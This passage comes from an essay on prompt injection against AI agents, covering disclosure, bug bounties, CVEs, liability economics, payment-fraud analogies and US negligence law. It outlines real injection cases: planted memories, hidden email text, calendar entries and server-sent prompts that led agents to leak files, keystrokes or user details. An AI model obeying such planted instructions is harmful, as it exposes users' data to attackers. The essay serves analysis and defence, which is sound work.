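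There are reasons for the difference. A flaw that lets an attacker steal a server key can expose every customer at once and might take months of skilled work to find, whereas an amateur can sometimes find a prompt injection in an afternoon. Still, a researcher who could look for either kind of flaw has a strong reason to look for the conventional one.

Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 before bonuses for prompt injections that cause real harm, such as unlocking someone's front door. Injections that only change what Gemini says don't qualify.

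Developers have also closed reports of serious attacks without fixing them, for several different reasons:

- **A safety issue.** In May 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a malicious web page or document could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a safety issue and not a security one. Rehberger then showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send him everything the user typed. OpenAI blocked that route in September, though outsiders could still plant memories.
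- **Intended behaviour.** In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden text in emails and shared files could steer Gemini's answers in Google Workspace. Google classed this as intended behaviour.
- **Out of scope.** In October 2025, Rehberger showed that an injection could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as a model safety issue, then said five days later that it should have accepted it.
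- **Outside the threat model.** In February 2026, the security company LayerX reported that a calendar entry could lead Claude's desktop app to run an attacker's code through its extensions. Anthropic declined to fix this because users choose which extensions to install and what to allow them to do.

Some of these reasons are defensible. A developer can't block every sentence that might fool its model, and a user who gives an agent control of a computer accepts some risk. But closing a report can leave a dangerous route open. VentureBeat reports that in January 2026, days after Anthropic launched Cowork, researchers at PromptArmor stole a user's files from it through an Anthropic web address that the product trusted. Rehberger's attack had used the same address three months earlier.

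When a developer rejects a report, it normally issues no advisory, so buyers hear about the problem only if the researcher publishes it. Researchers who want to be paid for their next report may choose not to publish, to stay on good terms with the developer.

### When a flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw, so everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. Security teams use these numbers to track what they need to fix. Several hundred organisations can assign them, and a large software company usually assigns them for its own products.

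The CVE system grew up around software that customers install and update. A flaw in an online service often got no CVE number, because the provider could fix it without any action by customers. In June 2024, Microsoft said it would start issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, which is why EchoLeak has one.

A CVE describes a particular weakness in a product. CVE-2025-55284, for example, concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An attacker who got text into the agent's context could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user. The entry attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of commands that the agent could run without approval, and Anthropic fixed it in a new version. The attack also required the model to follow the attacker's text, but the entry doesn't identify that as the flaw.

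The CVE system is poorly suited to recording a model's general susceptibility to injection, which has no faulty line of code and no version in which it is fixed. Two models could have equally clean CVE records even if one was ten times as easy to hijack. Counting CVEs can also mislead buyers about products, because a company that looks hard for flaws and reports them will have more CVEs than a company that doesn't.

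### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

Some security researchers think developers are right not to treat every injection as a flaw. Thacker argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that about 95% of the time, injection is only the delivery mechanism, and the vulnerability is whatever the application lets the model do afterwards.

Thacker imagines an application that lets people chat with their email. An attacker's message could make it leak a summary of the inbox by displaying an image from the attacker's site, sending an email or opening a web address. He counts these as three bugs because they need different fixes. The application could refuse to load images from unknown sites, ask the user before sending email, and open only addresses the user has supplied. Each fix works however the attacker words the message.

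Thacker says companies have rejected reports as duplicates because they all mentioned prompt injection, even though the underlying bugs were different. The researcher then loses a reward, and the second bug may stay open after the company fixes the first. Thacker advises researchers to name the harmful action in the report's title.

His view also changes what companies fix first, because blocking a route out of the application is a more certain improvement than further training. This is good advice for a deployer that can't retrain the model.

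It is less convincing as advice to a model's developer. Thacker's 95% is an estimate from his experience as a bounty hunter, and bounties mostly reward attacks with a visible result, such as stolen data. He accepts that some attacks have no such fix. If an agent reviews security logs, an attacker can plant text that makes it ignore a break-in. The company could have a person check every log, but that would defeat the purpose of using the agent. The Gray Swan scenario in which an agent hides an urgent email is similar.

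Treating injection as a delivery mechanism also shifts work from one developer to thousands of deployers, who must each close the routes out of their own application. If bounty programmes accept only application bugs, nobody has to improve the model in response to an outside report.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a security blog essay from mbgsec, makes the bolder argument that asking researchers to report each successful prompt privately only creates an illusion of security, because developers can't fix injection. When researchers find a new computer virus, they share its fingerprint so that others can recognise it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft. The essay proposes treating injections the same way and keeping private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design, which a developer can correct.

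The case for telling buyers about the risk is strong, but the comparison with viruses has a weakness. A virus's fingerprint lets other companies block the same file, but an attacker can reword an injection, as the essay acknowledges. Publishing an injection's text therefore helps defenders fairly little and gives criminals an attack that may work on several companies' models. Buyers could learn most of what they need from attack success rates and a description of the agent's design.

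### A bounty that developers fund together

In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a competition called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. The sponsors are Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI is not a sponsor, although it has worked with Gray Swan before.

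Joint funding suits this problem because the same attack often works on several companies' models, so a developer that pays for attacks on its own is partly paying for its rivals' research. Sharing the cost reduces that disincentive. Joint funding also reduces the bad publicity a developer risks by taking part, because the attackers target several companies' models instead of one.

Buyers should also learn more about real products from this competition than they could from its predecessor. Reflection AI says participants attack production agent harnesses, the software that runs the model and its tools. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the models on the public platform have their guardrails on. Weekly scenarios make it harder for developers to train for the test in advance.

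The prizes total more than seven times the $40,000 offered in the earlier Gray Swan competition, but they are small for companies of the sponsors' size. If the four sponsors contributed equally, each paid $75,000, less than half of OpenAI's maximum reward for one conventional flaw.

Fewer people are now both able and willing to attack agents, according to Fredrikson. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge. If Fredrikson is right, developers will have to pay more to learn the same amount about their products' resistance.

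Much of the testing remains private. Gray Swan runs separate tests for developers, and the vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI announced in November that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to probe its own defences. This work can make products safer, but buyers learn from it only if the developer publishes the results.

### What disclosure did to older software

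Studies of ordinary software flaws and data breaches give some idea of whether more disclosure would change what developers do.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, by Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007), studied 147 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 software companies. It compared each company's share price after the announcement with the price predicted from the rest of the market. On average, the company lost about 0.6% of its value. The loss was larger for severe flaws, for flaws with no patch ready, for small companies and for companies in competitive markets.

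For a company worth $100 billion, 0.6% is $600 million, enough to pay for a lot of security work. Investors may not impose the even larger penalty that the last finding might suggest for prompt injection, which never has a complete patch. They react to news, and they already know that every model is vulnerable. They may learn little from another successful injection unless it shows that one company's model is much worse than its rivals'. A flaw in an AI model also matters less to the share price of a company that earns most of its money from advertising or office software.

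In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues studied how fast software companies fix flaws. They used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, and from the security site SecurityFocus. CERT usually told the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, so the researchers could compare vendors' behaviour before and after disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

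For example, if a vendor had a 4% chance of releasing a patch in any week while the flaw was secret, it would have a 34% chance of releasing one within ten weeks. If disclosure raised the weekly chance to 10%, the ten-week chance would be 65%. Disclosure wasn't random, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of flaws that became public early. However, Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity and found similar results in a second set of data.

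This result should apply to the parts of an agent that a company can patch. An image that leaks data or an overly broad list of approved commands is an ordinary software bug, and publicity gives the company a reason to fix it quickly. The result is less relevant to the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, which a developer reduces through months of training. Publicity about one attack might encourage a developer to block that attack quickly and leave the general weakness alone.

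Breach-notification laws are a closer comparison, because they make companies report harm whether or not there is a flaw to fix. US states adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could estimate the laws' effect by comparing identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. After controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect.

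A 6.1% reduction is modest, and some of it could come from warned consumers watching their accounts more closely rather than from companies taking better care of data. Consumers could protect themselves in the same way after an agent leaks their records, but only if the company notices the leak and tells them.

Without a complete patch, buyers would need to see whether a developer's attack success rate falls with each release and how it compares with rivals' rates. An outside tester would have to choose the attacks and update them regularly, but still run some old ones on each new model so that the results stay comparable. It would also have to report results for repeated attempts, results with and without safeguards, and how much ordinary work the safeguards block. The results would have to include developers that did badly, or those that took part would again be the only ones with a failure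 rate to criticise.

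## Which party should bear the loss, in theory and in payment fraud

Better disclosure helps people who are choosing a product, but a clinic's patients don't choose the model behind the clinic's agent, so attack success rates don't help them. The law can give developers and deployers another reason to take care by making one or both pay when an injection causes harm.

### Negligence and strict liability

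Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the standard economic analysis of this choice. His *Liability for Accidents* (2008) describes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident always pays for the harm. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than due care, the level of care that courts require.

Suppose only the developer can reduce losses from prompt injection, and $150,000 of training would cut expected losses from $1 million to $400,000. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the training because its total expected cost falls from $1 million to $550,000. Under negligence, it also pays for the training if courts treat that training as due care, because it then pays only the $150,000. Both rules produce the right amount of training, but the remaining $400,000 in expected losses falls on the developer under strict liability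 and on the victims under negligence.

The choice of liability rule affects how much people use the product, and *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes this effect central to its comparison. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for the remaining losses, so its prices don't include them and customers use agents for some jobs that aren't worth the risk. Under strict liability, the developer pays for those losses, so its prices include the risk. Courts also have less to decide under strict liability, because they have to measure the harm but not judge how much training was enough.

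### When both parties can take care

With prompt injection, the deployer can also prevent losses by limiting what the agent may read and do. Suppose an agent handles files belonging to a company's clients, who would lose an expected $1 million a year if nobody took precautions. The developer can train the model to resist injection for $150,000, and the deployer can restrict permissions at a cost of $150,000, mostly in lost convenience. Each precaution cuts whatever loss remains by 60%, so one leaves an expected loss of $400,000 and both leave $160,000.

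The total cost to society is lowest, at $460,000, with both precautions. The table shows what happens under different rules if each company minimises its own costs and the two can't make a side deal.

| Who pays the clients | Developer trains | Deployer restricts | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, always | Yes | No | $550,000 |
| Deployer, always | No | Yes | $550,000 |
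| Each pays half | Only one of them takes its precaution | | $550,000 |
| Only a company that was careless | Yes | Yes | $460,000 |
| Deployer, unless the developer was careless | Yes | Yes | $460,000 |

A deployer that bears none of the loss has no reason to accept the inconvenience of restrictions, and a developer that bears none has no reason to train the model to resist injection. Splitting the loss equally doesn't solve the problem in this example. Once the deployer has restricted the agent, training would prevent another $240,000 of loss, but the developer would save only $120,000, which is less than the $150,000 that training costs.

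Negligence works better because a careless company bears the whole loss. If the deployer has already restricted permissions, a developer that skips training owes $400,000, so it spends the $150,000 on training. The deployer faces the same choice. But when both are careful, the clients still lose $160,000 and receive no compensation. The last rule in the table keeps both precautions and compensates the clients.

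All of this depends on courts setting the right standard of care for each company. Even then, Shavell showed that no rule based on care alone can give both parties the right incentives to limit their activity. If the deployer bears the remaining loss, it will weigh that loss before connecting another database, but the developer will ignore it when deciding how widely to sell its agents.

Companies can also undo a legal rule by contract. Tsoy found that moving existing losses from deployers to the developer changes only the fees. An appendix considers new liability, for harm that neither company paid for before. New liability encourages training because each improvement in safety saves more money. But some of the harm would remain however much the developer trained, and paying for it makes the model less profitable, so companies use it less and improving it is worth less. New liability therefore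 increases training only if training can prevent enough of the harm.

### Developer liability and operator liability

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a model of this choice for cases where an AI system confidently makes something up. The "operator" is an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate, and a third party suffers if the decision is wrong. Events happen in this order:

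1. The developer decides in private how much to spend on accuracy, then sets a price.
2. The expert sees the price but not the accuracy, and decides whether to buy.
3. The AI recommends a risky action or a safe one. A reliable system is always right, and an unreliable one guesses, so it is right half the time.
4. The expert can pay to check the recommendation. Checking catches some hallucinations but not all of them.
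5. The expert acts. A risky action that goes wrong hurts the third party by more than the expert stood to gain, and it also damages the expert's reputation.

If the operator pays for the harm, it checks and acts exactly as society would want, because it bears all the consequences of its decision. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't pay for accidents and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see.

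If the developer has to compensate the patient, it invests in accuracy, although still less than is ideal. The expert then tends to check too little and take too many risks, because someone else will pay. When reputation matters a lot, an expert who knows they won't bother to check may instead avoid the AI altogether for fear of an embarrassing mistake.

Checking also weakens the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. If experts catch 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer saves only a fifth as much from each improvement as it would if nobody checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that better human checking can therefore make the AI system less accurate.

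Operator liability can be the better rule only if checking is worthwhile and the system is reliable enough to use but not to leave unchecked. With the numbers from De Chiara and colleagues' worked example, operator liability does better when the system, without further investment, is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time. Below that range, nobody uses the system under either rule. Above it, developer liability does better because the accuracy it adds is worth more than the checking it discourages. They conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves.

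They also consider making the developer pay only if the operator checked. That rule further narrows the case for operator liability, because it rewards both checking and accuracy. But the operator would have to prove that it checked, and sometimes what it found, and some operators would check only to escape liability.

The result most relevant to prompt injection is that if accuracy is public, operator liability produces the ideal outcome for both parties, because customers will pay for a better system. What buyers can see also explains why the model's results differ from Tsoy's. Who is liable at first matters little in Tsoy's model, where deployers know how much safety training the developer has done before they negotiate the fee, but it matters a great deal in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, where they don't know. Deployers today are somewhere between the two, because they can see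 some published attack success rates but can't easily compare them.

When an injection steals a deployer's own data, current contracts mostly amount to operator liability. Under the model, developers would then spend nothing on resistance, but several clearly do spend on it. The model leaves out the developer's reputation and test results that reach buyers, both of which probably matter.

### Why an attacker changes the answer

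Unlike hallucinations, which happen by chance, prompt injections come from attackers who look for whatever the defences miss. Suppose an agent has ten routes by which an injection could succeed, and its defences stop 99% of attempts on nine of them but only 80% on the tenth. Attempts spread evenly across the routes would succeed 2.9% of the time. An attacker who finds the weak route would succeed 20% of the time, and improving the defences on the other nine wouldn't lower that rate.

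Checking is also less dependable. De Chiara and colleagues assume a check catches a fixed share of errors, but a skilled attacker will choose injections that leave nothing odd in the agent's answer, as participants in the Gray Swan competition generally had to. A deployer that pays for every loss has a strong reason to check, but checking the answer won't reveal these injections.

Permissions are different, because they limit the damage no matter what the attacker writes. An agent that can't open the payroll file can't leak it. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the expert can avoid the risky action but can't make its consequences smaller. With injection, deployers can use permissions to limit the damage, which strengthens the case for leaving part of the loss with them even after models become very resistant, especially since an attacker can use one successful injection many times.

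*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the law and economics of agents, proposes dividing losses by type of risk instead of by a single overall rule, with responsibility for each risk falling on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control it. The agent's provider would answer for actions beyond what the customer authorised and for privacy breaches the agent causes. The account holder would answer for overriding required warnings, and the platform the agent visits would answer for its own careless security.

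A rule based on control is hard to apply because an injection usually gets through several defences with different owners. If a model obeys a malicious email and the deployer had given the agent access to every file in the company, the model's developer and the deployer could each have prevented the theft. Someone must still decide how much each failure mattered.

### Untraceable harm and companies that can't pay

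*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it would be sued at all, and how much each system costs to run. Liability for prompt injection has serious problems with the second and third, because the responsible party may be unable to pay or may never be sued.

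To recover a loss, a victim has to discover the leak, trace it to an injection and show whose defences failed. In the one-developer model, if victims can trace the harm to a fully liable developer only one time in four, the developer expects to pay 25 cents for each dollar of harm. It has the same incentive as if it were sure to bear 25% of the loss, so it spends $4 million when the ideal is $9 million. If victims can trace the harm only one time in 25, it spends $1 million.

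Courts could make up for this by multiplying damages. If one leak in four leads to a successful claim, charging four times the harm restores the full incentive, so a developer successfully sued over a $5 million leak would pay $20 million. The right multiple is hard to find because nobody knows how many leaks remain undiscovered. The developer would also have a reason to prioritize attacks that victims can trace over those that leave no evidence.

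Companies partly control how traceable their products are. If logs help victims win lawsuits, a company that expects to lose has a reason to keep fewer logs. *Delegation Rights* would make the agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs. A court could go further and presume that the provider's defences failed if the logs are missing. But detailed logs also contain sensitive data, so keeping them gives thieves another target.

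Some companies are what economists call judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for the harm they cause even if a victim traced it to them. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, but the start-up can lose at most its $2 million, so its expected cost is only $20,000 a year. It won't spend more than that each year to remove the risk.

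One remedy is to make the developer pay for any losses the deployer can't cover. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis in which Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier found that placing this kind of liability on manufacturers can be desirable when their customers harm other people. The developer would then have a reason to train its model better and to ask smaller customers how they plan to use it. It might also refuse to sell to them or charge them more, which would favour large deployers.

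*Delegation Rights* suggests instead that providers of high-risk agents may have to carry insurance or post a bond before operating. A $50 million bond would raise the start-up's expected cost from $20,000 to about $500,000, which is still only a tenth of the expected loss.

### Judging defences after an attack

In a negligence case, a court must decide whether the precautions were reasonable before the attack, even though it knows that they failed. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of this knowledge in a 1995 experiment. About a quarter of one group said that a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that the city had gone without the same precaution and that a flood had happened, and 57% of that group said the city had been negligent.

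This hindsight bias may be especially strong in injection cases. A victim's lawyer can show a jury the exact sentence that fooled the model, which a simple filter would have blocked. But before the attack, the developer would have had to guess that sentence from among countless others. A fairer test would compare the model's resistance to injection, measured before the attack, with that of similar models on sale at the time.

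If courts find even careful developers negligent whenever an attack succeeds, negligence becomes strict liability in practice. Developers would still have a reason to train their models to resist attacks, but deployers that expected the developer to pay would have less reason to restrict their agents. Developers might also spend money on precautions that look good in court instead of ones that stop more attacks.

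Juries may also blame the AI system itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data, and in another, a confidential manuscript leaked. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

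Among jurors whose answers passed an attention check, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. One juror in the manuscript case first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. The juror later divided all the fault among the other three, giving the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. If the company had absorbed the system's share, it would have ended with 55%. If the loss were $100,000 and the victim's share of the fault were deducted, the victim would recover $75,000 instead of $90,000.

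In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI system, the company absorbed less than all of the system's share. Much of that was because jurors scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% of cases the victim or user received a larger share than proportional scaling would explain. The study wasn't about prompt injection, and the jurors answered online, without lawyers or deliberation. Still, if real jurors behave similarly, companies that run AI systems will bear less of the loss than they would in a simple liability model.

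Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow use of joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who was partly at fault. If a bankrupt deployer were 90% responsible for a leak and a careless developer 10%, the developer would pay everything. This protects victims when a company can't pay, but it can also make the developer pay mostly for harm from permissions that somebody else chose.

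### Making whoever plants the injection pay

An attacker who plants an injection could prevent the harm for free by not planting it. Making the attacker pay would be the simplest solution if victims could find the attacker and the attacker had the money. Both conditions are sometimes met, as with the 31 companies that Microsoft found hiding prompts behind "summarize" buttons.

In a more striking example, The Hacker News reports that a software developer was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent in late November or early December 2026. After about an hour, some ordinary requests began returning a long block of English text asking the agent for the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The requests required none of this information.

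The developer sent nothing and posted his findings on a Chinese forum. He had repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the replies came with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. This suggested that they came from the company's servers, not from a tampered copy of the tool. On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts and said that a high rate of requests had triggered its anti-abuse measure. A high request rate doesn't fully explain the case, because a single request carrying the tool's identifier could also trigger the text.

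Alibaba Cloud is easy to identify and can afford to pay, and it promised to stop within days of a forum post, apparently without a lawsuit. Ordinary damages, which compensate only for proven losses, might have given it little reason to stop. A court might award nothing, because there is no sign that any agent returned the data. A fixed payment for each attempt would be a stronger deterrent, but a court would still have to separate abusive prompts from legitimate messages to agents, such as a website's notice to slow down.

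Anonymous criminals are much harder to deter this way. If a thief expects to gain $10,000 from an injection and has a 1% chance of having to pay, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million to make the crime unprofitable. Few thieves could pay that, and many live in countries that won't help collect it. Prison can deter some of them, but victims will usually have to seek compensation from the deployer or developer.

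### What happened when payment losses moved

Banks, shops and customers have argued for decades about who should bear the losses from payment fraud, and the rules have changed several times. Liability should work better for payment fraud than for prompt injection, because victims can see on a bank statement what is missing, transaction records identify the companies on each side, and those companies can usually pay.

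**Disputed cash withdrawals.** When cash machines spread in the 1980s, customers began complaining about withdrawals they hadn't made. In the United States, a federal rule, Regulation E, generally required the bank to refund the customer unless it could show the customer had authorised the withdrawal. British banks could often insist that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. In 1994, a British court convicted a police officer, John Munden, of attempted fraud after he complained about six withdrawals. He won his appeal two years later.

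Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, investigated these disputes in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and found that many thefts came from simple failures, such as dishonest staff and badly run systems. In 2006, he and Tyler Moore observed that British banks had spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore blamed moral hazard, because staff who knew that the bank would reject complaints became careless. American banks had worried that customers would make false claims, but Anderson put the cost at only about $15,000 a year for an average bank.

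This is the most famous example of misplaced liability in computer security, but the evidence is fairly weak. It compares two countries whose banks also differed in size, technology and record-keeping, rather than one country before and after a change in liability. Still, the example shows why spending can be a poor measure of effort. A bank that can win disputes by calling its system secure may buy security that helps it in court and ignore dishonest employees. An AI developer could similarly spend a lot on tests that make its model look resistant to prompt injection.

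Until October 2015, when a criminal used a counterfeit copy of an American payment card in a shop, the bank that issued the original card usually paid for the loss. Shops therefore had little reason to buy terminals that could read chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. The card networks then shifted the loss to whichever side had the weaker technology. A shop without a chip terminal now paid for counterfeit copies of chip cards, while the bank still paid if the original card had no chip.

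Visa reported that the number of American locations accepting chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in March 2019. It also reported that counterfeit losses fell 87% over the same period among merchants that had upgraded. The effect on total card fraud was smaller. The table's card figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018). Its figures for a British rule on scams are annual data from UK Finance, the British banking trade body.

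| Type of fraud | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US cards, in person | $3.68 billion (2015) | $2.91 billion (2016) | −21% |
| US cards, remote | $3.40 billion (2015) | $4.57 billion (2016) | +34% |
| UK payment scams, losses | £459.7 million (2023) | £450.7 million (2024) | −2% |
| UK payment scams, cases | 232,429 (2023) | 185,733 (2024) | −20% |

Total American card fraud rose by about 6% between 2015 and 2016. Some criminals probably moved online, where a chip doesn't help, but online shopping was growing anyway and large data breaches had given criminals plenty of card numbers. The fall in counterfeiting also has more than one explanation. Banks had begun issuing chip cards before the deadline, partly in response to those breaches, and some shops would have bought new terminals without the new rule. Still, the timing and speed of adoption suggest that the rule mattered.

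A fall in fraud doesn't prove that the spending was worthwhile either. The National Retail Federation, which represents American shops, put the cost of the change at around $30 billion. At the 2016 rate, the saving on in-person fraud would take almost 40 years to cover that. This overstates the payback time, because the federation had an interest in a high estimate and in-person fraud would probably have kept growing without chips. But the comparison still shows how a liability rule can also lead companies to spend too much.

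The card networks' rule depended on whether a shop had a chip terminal, which anyone can check, so it needed no argument about reasonable care and left little room for hindsight. Courts dealing with prompt injection would lack such a simple test, because no equivalent feature makes a model secure. A rule could use an attack success rate instead, but the threshold would need frequent revision as attackers improved.

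In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves, perhaps by posing as their bank. British banks used to refund some victims under a voluntary code, and the bank that received the money usually contributed little. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required refunds of up to £85,000 for most such payments within the UK, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

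The rule moved losses away from victims. In 2023, before it took effect, victims got back 62% of their money, according to UK Finance. In the rule's first three months, they got back 86% of the losses it covered.

Its effect on fraud is much less clear. The number of cases fell by a fifth in 2024, but the rule was in force for less than three months of that year. Some banks may have improved their checks before it took effect. Others were extending a service that compares the recipient's name with the name on the account, and from the end of October a separate law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. In the first half of 2025, losses rose 12% from a year earlier, even though cases fell. Investment scams, in which victims tend to lose large sums, drove the increase.

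Critics of the rule warned that customers would become careless if banks refunded them. The fall in cases doesn't support this, although carelessness could also increase the amount lost in each scam. Customers still have some reason to be careful, because victims have to spend time reporting the crime and can't be certain of a refund.

The British rule makes the receiving bank pay half, which is the part most relevant to AI developers. That bank has no contract with the victim, but it can notice a newly opened account that receives large sums and empties within minutes. Splitting the loss gives it a reason to act, while the sending bank still has a reason to question a strange payment. A developer likewise has no contract with most data owners, but it can train the model that handles their data.

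The rule doesn't require the companies that run websites where scams begin to contribute to refunds, though UK Finance traced about 70% of cases in 2024 to online sources, such as social media and fake advertisements. Banks can question or block a payment, but they can't take down the advertisement that led to it.

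## Liability law today and the proposals to change it

No rule like Britain's scam refund rule covers AI developers. Someone whose data leaked through an agent hijacked by prompt injection therefore has to bring an ordinary lawsuit, under doctrines that judges developed mostly for physical accidents.

Suppose a stranger sends a medical clinic an email with hidden instructions. The clinic's AI agent follows them and sends a patient's file to the stranger, who takes out a loan in the patient's name. Clearing it up costs her $3,000. The agent runs on a model from a developer she has never dealt with, and she sues that developer.

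### The patient's claim in the United States

Her most natural claim is negligence. She has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Most of this is governed by state law, which varies from state to state.

State courts disagree about whether an organisation that holds personal data owes a duty of care to the people concerned. In 2018, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that the hospital group UPMC had to take reasonable care of its employees' data, which hackers had stolen. A year later, Georgia's Supreme Court found no such duty after a state employee accidentally emailed the details of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. When a prompt injection causes an AI agent to leak personal data, the leak looks a lot like the one in the Georgia case.

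The developer is one step further removed from the patient, because it never collected the patient's data. It would also argue that a criminal caused the harm. Courts often reject that argument when the defendant's own conduct made the crime more likely and the crime was foreseeable. Foreseeability should be easy to prove here, since developers publish figures on how often injections succeed.

Agency law, which makes people answer for those who act on their behalf, mostly places liability on the clinic. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes an exception, in which a court let job applicants bring discrimination claims directly against Workday, which makes hiring software. The theory was that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. But Workday ran that tool itself, and Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility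 Flows* (2026) finds it unclear how agency law would extend to a company that only trained the model.

To prove carelessness, the patient would compare what a precaution would have cost with the harm it would have prevented. American judges have used this comparison since a 1947 case about a drifting barge, and it is close to the economic definition of underinvestment. Her best evidence would be a rival's model that resisted the same attacks. The developer could reply that its defences were normal for the industry, but that wouldn't necessarily clear it. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most owners didn't yet supply them.

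The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards harden, according to PYMNTS. Another firm, Foley & Lardner, thinks it unclear whether failing to test for prompt injection would lead to a negligence claim, a product liability claim or liability under some future law.

### Proving that a better model would have stopped the attack

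The patient must also show that the leak probably wouldn't have happened if the developer had been careful. Suppose attacks like this one succeed with probability *p* against the developer's model and *q* against the model it should have built. If every attack that beats the better model also beats the worse one, the chance that the better model would have stopped a successful attack is

1 − *q*/*p*.

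Someone who sues a developer over a prompt injection attack usually has to show a more than 50% chance that careful training would have stopped it. The training would therefore have to cut the attack success rate by more than half. If it would have cut the rate from 4% to 1%, the chance is 75%, and she wins on this point. If it would have cut the rate from 3% to 2%, the chance is only 33%, and she loses.

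Liability law does not give developers the full incentive to make improvements that would stop only some attacks. A developer that skips an improvement that would have stopped a third of successful attacks is responsible for one theft in three, but no individual victim can show that the improvement would have prevented hers. Some states let patients recover part of their loss when a doctor's mistake reduced their chance of survival, but courts have mostly kept that rule to medical cases.

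A jury might also decide that the clinic should never have let one agent both read strangers' email and open medical records, which in many states would reduce what the developer owes. Some states let the jury assign a share of the fault to the thief, who will probably never pay it.

### Losses that negligence law leaves out

Even a careless developer might owe the patient nothing because of the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering financial losses in negligence unless they also suffered a physical injury or property damage. The rule exists partly to limit liability. When a gas leak in 2015 drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb, local businesses lost customers, but California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover their lost income from the gas company.

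Courts are divided on how the rule applies to stolen data. In 2018, a federal appeals court rejected claims by banks that had replaced cards and refunded customers after hackers broke into a grocery chain's payment system. The Pennsylvania court in the UPMC case allowed employees to claim their financial losses, reasoning that the duty to protect their data existed independently of any contract. The patient's $3,000 loss is purely financial, so her claim might succeed in Pennsylvania but fail in a state that applies the rule strictly.

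Most people whose data is leaked can't show a financial loss, and US federal courts hear only claims from people who have suffered, or imminently face, a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages, because their reports had been sent to outside businesses. When data is stolen, several appeals courts now consider whether the thief targeted it, whether any of it has been misused, and how sensitive it is. Victims of prompt injection should do fairly well on the first factor, because an attacker who plants an instruction to send out files is deliberately seeking data.

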